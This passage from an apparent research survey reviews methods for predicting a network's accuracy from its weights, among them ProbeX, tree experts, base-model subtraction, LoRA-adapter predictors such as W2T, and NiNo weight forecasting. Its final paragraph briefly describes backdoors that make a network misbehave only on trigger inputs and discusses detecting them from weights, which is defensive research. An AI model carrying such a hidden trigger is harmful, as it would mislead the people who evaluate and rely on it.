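| ProbeX | 84.2 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |

Layer statistics are almost useless for this task on the transformers, although they ranked fine-tuned transformers by accuracy well when the base models were familiar. The overall spread of a layer's weights can show how well training went but apparently not what the network learned. ProbeX's results don't show that it can predict accuracy. Horwitz and colleagues treat the training classes as a proxy for what a network can recognise, and the supplement to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* leaves other prediction tasks to future work.

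To send each network in a mixed collection to the right expert, the group's router clusters the networks by the distances between their weights in a single layer, then assigns each new network to the nearest cluster centre. It made no mistakes, and clustering up to 10,000 networks took less than five minutes. However, there is no expert for a network from a new tree, which the group calls a primary limitation.

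How much that matters depends on how public models are distributed across model trees. Among about 250,000 Hugging Face models with information about their pretraining, 20 trees contained half of the models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained more than 70%. Experts could therefore serve most of the documented fine-tuned models, but these figures exclude models that don't declare a base model.

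### The choice of layer

The group also fine-tuned 10,000 copies of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, each on a few pictures of one kind of object. They trained ProbeX to map a copy's weights to a numerical representation of the object's name, so that it could name objects absent from its training. It was right 89.8% of the time when choosing among 30 new classes, and 50.5% of the time when choosing among 150 from a collection with fewer copies per class.

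These scores depend heavily on which layer ProbeX uses. The group chose the layer with the best validation accuracy on familiar classes, 97.4%, and it was also the best of the top ten on new classes. The runner-up reached 95.8% on familiar classes but only 83.2% on new ones. Another layer reached 94.6% on familiar classes and 66.5% on new ones, while one with only 86.6% on familiar classes reached 84.8% on new ones. Validation accuracy on familiar classes is therefore an unreliable guide to the best layer for new ones, and anyone who applies the method to another model family would have to repeat the search. The same approach did not work for new classes on the image classifiers.

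### Subtracting the base model

Since the networks in a tree differ only in what fine-tuning changed, *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's layer before probing. With an otherwise unchanged predictor, this raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for the ResNet, from 92.4% to 95.9% for the transformer pretrained with labels and from 81.2% to 83.8% for MAE, while accuracy for DINO stayed at 77.9%. Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size did not reliably help, so the gain comes from removing the base, not merely from shifting the inputs.

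When the base model is unavailable, the average of a tree's training networks is a good substitute, and refining that average during training gave the best accuracy on every tree, from 79.1% for DINO to 97.3% for the ResNet. It matters more that the averaged networks all come from the same tree. Replacing 5% of them with the most similar networks from other trees lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and replacing 10% lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

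Subtraction also makes it easier for trees to share a predictor. Replacing the four separate encoders with one lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on raw weights but by only 1.4 points with the refined reference. Each tree still has its own probes and reference, so a new tree needs labelled networks. Shin and colleagues tested only vision models and name language models as the most promising next step.

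### Reading the accuracy of language-model adapters

The best evidence on language models comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. LoRA freezes the base model and trains an adapter, which adds an update $\Delta W=BA$ to some of the model's weight matrices, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8 (the number of columns in $B$), the adapter stores 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The adapter already gives the change from the base model, so a predictor that uses it doesn't need to subtract the base weights.

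Adapters have their own symmetry, since for any invertible matrix $G$, the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ gives the same update as $B$ and $A$. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes the stored numbers but not the model's behaviour.

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, built several predictors that respect this symmetry and used them for tasks including predicting the reasoning accuracy of language-model adapters. Their main design shrinks $B$ and $A$ with learned matrices, multiplies the results and passes the small product to an ordinary neural network. They also point out that the singular values of the update, although unaffected by the symmetry, do not change when the sign of $B$ is flipped. Such a flip reverses the update and can ruin the model.

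*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) instead converts every adapter to a standard form. It splits each update into its singular components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and turns every component into a token. One transformer combines the tokens within each adapted matrix, and another combines the results across the model.

For accuracy prediction, they used adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, and the model's scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They trained on 80% of the adapters, validated on 10% and tested on 10%. The table gives the test results, with errors in percentage points. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which depends only on order, like Kendall's τ, but usually gives higher numbers.

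| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the raw numbers | 1.29 | 3.31 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| Transformer on the raw numbers | 0.77 | 1.76 | 0.922 | 0.713 |
| Putterman and colleagues' design | 0.43 | 1.90 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| W2T | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.990 | 0.954 |

The errors and correlations imply that the true scores have a standard deviation of about five points, so W2T's errors are small compared with the differences it has to detect. Its rank correlation of 0.954 also means that it does more than identify a few failed adapters. The transformer that takes raw numbers as input may do little more than that, since its linear correlation is high but its rank correlation is much lower.

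This predictor estimates a multi-billion-weight language model's benchmark score from weights alone. But every adapter belongs to the same base model, and the predictor was trained on adapters with known scores on the same benchmark. The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only the adapters' training settings.

The group did test the encoder trained on ARC-Easy scores on other tasks, using it without further training to find adapters trained for the same task as a given one. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 99.1 for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of questions of the same kind, 88.0 for programming problems, 50.8 for yes-or-no reading questions and 25.0 for school mathematics, where comparing the raw weights scored 33.4. The encoder has learned something beyond one benchmark, but how much depends strongly on the task. Finding similar adapters is also easier than predicting their scores.

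Other researchers train language models to read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that one method, Weight Oracles, simulates small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases. It also reports that another method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains adapters to describe what fine-tuning changed. Neither involves predicting a large model's benchmark scores.

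### Forecasting weights at 111 million parameters

The largest network given to a graph metanetwork so far appears to be a language model with about 111 million weights, but the metanetwork's task was to forecast the model's weights rather than its performance. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) introduced this metanetwork, NiNo, to shorten training. After every 1,000 steps of ordinary training, NiNo uses five snapshots of the weights, saved 200 steps apart, to predict how each weight will change. Ordinary training then resumes from the predicted weights.

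NiNo was trained on 1,000 small image classifiers and language models with 14,000 to 1.6 million weights. On nine small tasks, reaching a target performance took 49% fewer training steps on average with NiNo. The reduction was about 40% on a language model with 7 million weights, about 15% on one with 29 million, and about 30% on one with 111 million that follows the design of Llama 3.

The structure of the networks changed less than the increase from 1.6 to 111 million parameters suggests. The 29-million and 111-million models both have six layers of 384 units, and much of the difference in their size comes from Llama's larger vocabulary. The networks NiNo was applied to grew from at most 32 units wide to 384, a factor of 12, and from three layers to six. Memory and time were also constraints at this size. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that NiNo could process only a 5% sample of the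 edges and that each prediction took more than ten seconds.

This success is little evidence that accuracy can be predicted from weights, because forecasting weights is easier in several ways. The snapshots come from the same run that NiNo extends, so they already show the recent trend of each weight. Fitting a straight line to that trend, with more emphasis on recent values, saved 28% of the steps without any learning from other networks. NiNo also divides each layer's weights by their standard deviation and restores the scale afterwards, so it never has to compare the weights of different networks on a common scale. The next 1,000 steps of training can also correct a somewhat inaccurate forecast.

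Weight forecasting also needs no separate labelling, because every later checkpoint gives the correct value of every weight, whereas a network provides only one accuracy for each test. Even with a perfect forecast of the weights, someone would still have to run the future network to measure its accuracy. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* makes the same distinction between predicting one run's future weights and predicting the future performance of many runs in order to choose among them.

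### The shortage of labelled large models

The main argument against reading the abilities of large models from their weights is that few labelled networks of that size exist. Under the common rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, the compute needed to pretrain a language model grows roughly with the square of its size, so one model with 35 billion weights takes about as much compute as 10,000 models with 350 million.

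Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, identify the lack of a curated population of language models as an obstacle to the field. They trained a population of 300 GPT-2 models, 100 at each of three sizes (51, 124 and 355 million weights), on varying mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. To save compute, the 100 models of each size share the first 85% of their training. This takes about a sixth of the compute of 100 separate runs, but it gives all models of one size a single common ancestor.

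The mixture of text used in the last phase of training clearly affects the weights. Among models trained on a single kind of text in that phase, the kind of text explains about 92% of the variation in weights at the smallest model size and 82% at the largest, after correction for chance. For models trained on blends, a quadratic function of the mixture predicts only 15% to 35% of the variation.

The models in the zoo score within a few points of guessing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A predictor trained on them would have almost no examples of networks that can do the task, so it could not learn what the ability looks like in the weights. The same problem would arise for any skill that appears only in much larger models.

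A predictor trained only on small networks has to extrapolate in size, accuracy, training recipe and base model at once when applied to a large pretrained model. H-GMN lost most of its ranking ability in separate tests on larger networks and on an unseen base model. Nobody has shown that a predictor still works when size and base model change together, let alone when all four do.

There are four main replies to this argument, and each needs evidence that does not yet exist.

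Predictors trained on narrow networks kept their scores on networks at least 32 times wider when the wide ones followed the μP scaling rule. To matter for large language models, this result would have to hold for transformers that also grow in depth and training length. The GPT-2 zoos could provide a first test because the same training mixtures recur at all three model sizes. One could train a predictor on the 51-million-weight models and use it to estimate how well the 355-million-weight models predict unseen French text. To be useful, it would have to beat estimates based on the share of French in the training data or on the result of the small model with the same mixture.

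Training one expert per base model is the approach with the best evidence, since W2T and the tree experts both work within a family. It remains to be shown how few labelled descendants are enough and whether an expert for one benchmark is useful for another. Collecting more labelled descendants cannot extend the approach to a newly pretrained model, which is the root of its own tree and has no relatives to learn from until someone fine-tunes it. Experts can therefore help to choose among fine-tuned versions of a model, but not to find out what a new base model can do.

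**Training on public hubs.** Hugging Face hosts many large networks, and one encoder has already been trained on 2,000 of its vision models. But Falk and colleagues list unknown performance among the difficulties of such a collection, so the labels needed to train a performance predictor are missing. Someone would have to run the evaluations at least once, although the predictor is meant to replace them. A convincing test would then fit a predictor on some model trees (groups of models fine-tuned from a common ancestor) and apply it unchanged to others.

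A predictor can also use a model's responses to a few inputs. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes attaching a LoRA adapter to a frozen language model and training the adapter to estimate the model's performance from the inputs it processes. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar weights, because the predictor runs the model instead of interpreting its weights. But the method no longer predicts from weights alone, so to be useful it has to be more accurate than an ordinary evaluation that uses the same amount of computation.

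### Compared with running an evaluation

Ordinary evaluation needs no model zoo and works on any base model of any size. At a true accuracy of 80%, a test of 400 questions is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. W2T's average error is smaller, at 0.32 points, but only for adapters of one model on one benchmark, and after training on many already evaluated adapters. If a predictor needs 1,000 evaluated adapters, it saves about 90% of the evaluations on a collection of 10,000 but none on a collection of 1,000. Each new benchmark requires evaluating the training adapters again.

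Predicting a model's scores from other scores is also an alternative to reading its weights. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that developers now report dozens of benchmarks for a new model, such as 40 language results for Qwen3.5 and 43 results for Kimi K2.5, and that these results are far from independent. Its method, BenchPress, predicts a model's remaining scores from the known ones, and its error falls quickly as more scores become available. *ModelLens* (2026) learns from leaderboards to rank models for a particular task without using their weights or running them. Both methods depend on published scores, which mix different prompts, graders and benchmark versions. But they can use results from models of every size and developer, a range of data that weight-based predictors for large models lack.

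Weights have a clearer advantage where an evaluation can miss the property of interest. A backdoor, for example, makes a network misbehave only on inputs with a particular trigger, so a test set without the trigger will not reveal it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues included backdoor detection in ResNet-18s among their tasks, and Putterman and colleagues list detecting harmful fine-tuned models as a possible use of adapter weights. Such a detector would have the same problem with unfamiliar base models as an accuracy predictor, and training it would also require examples of the hidden behaviour.
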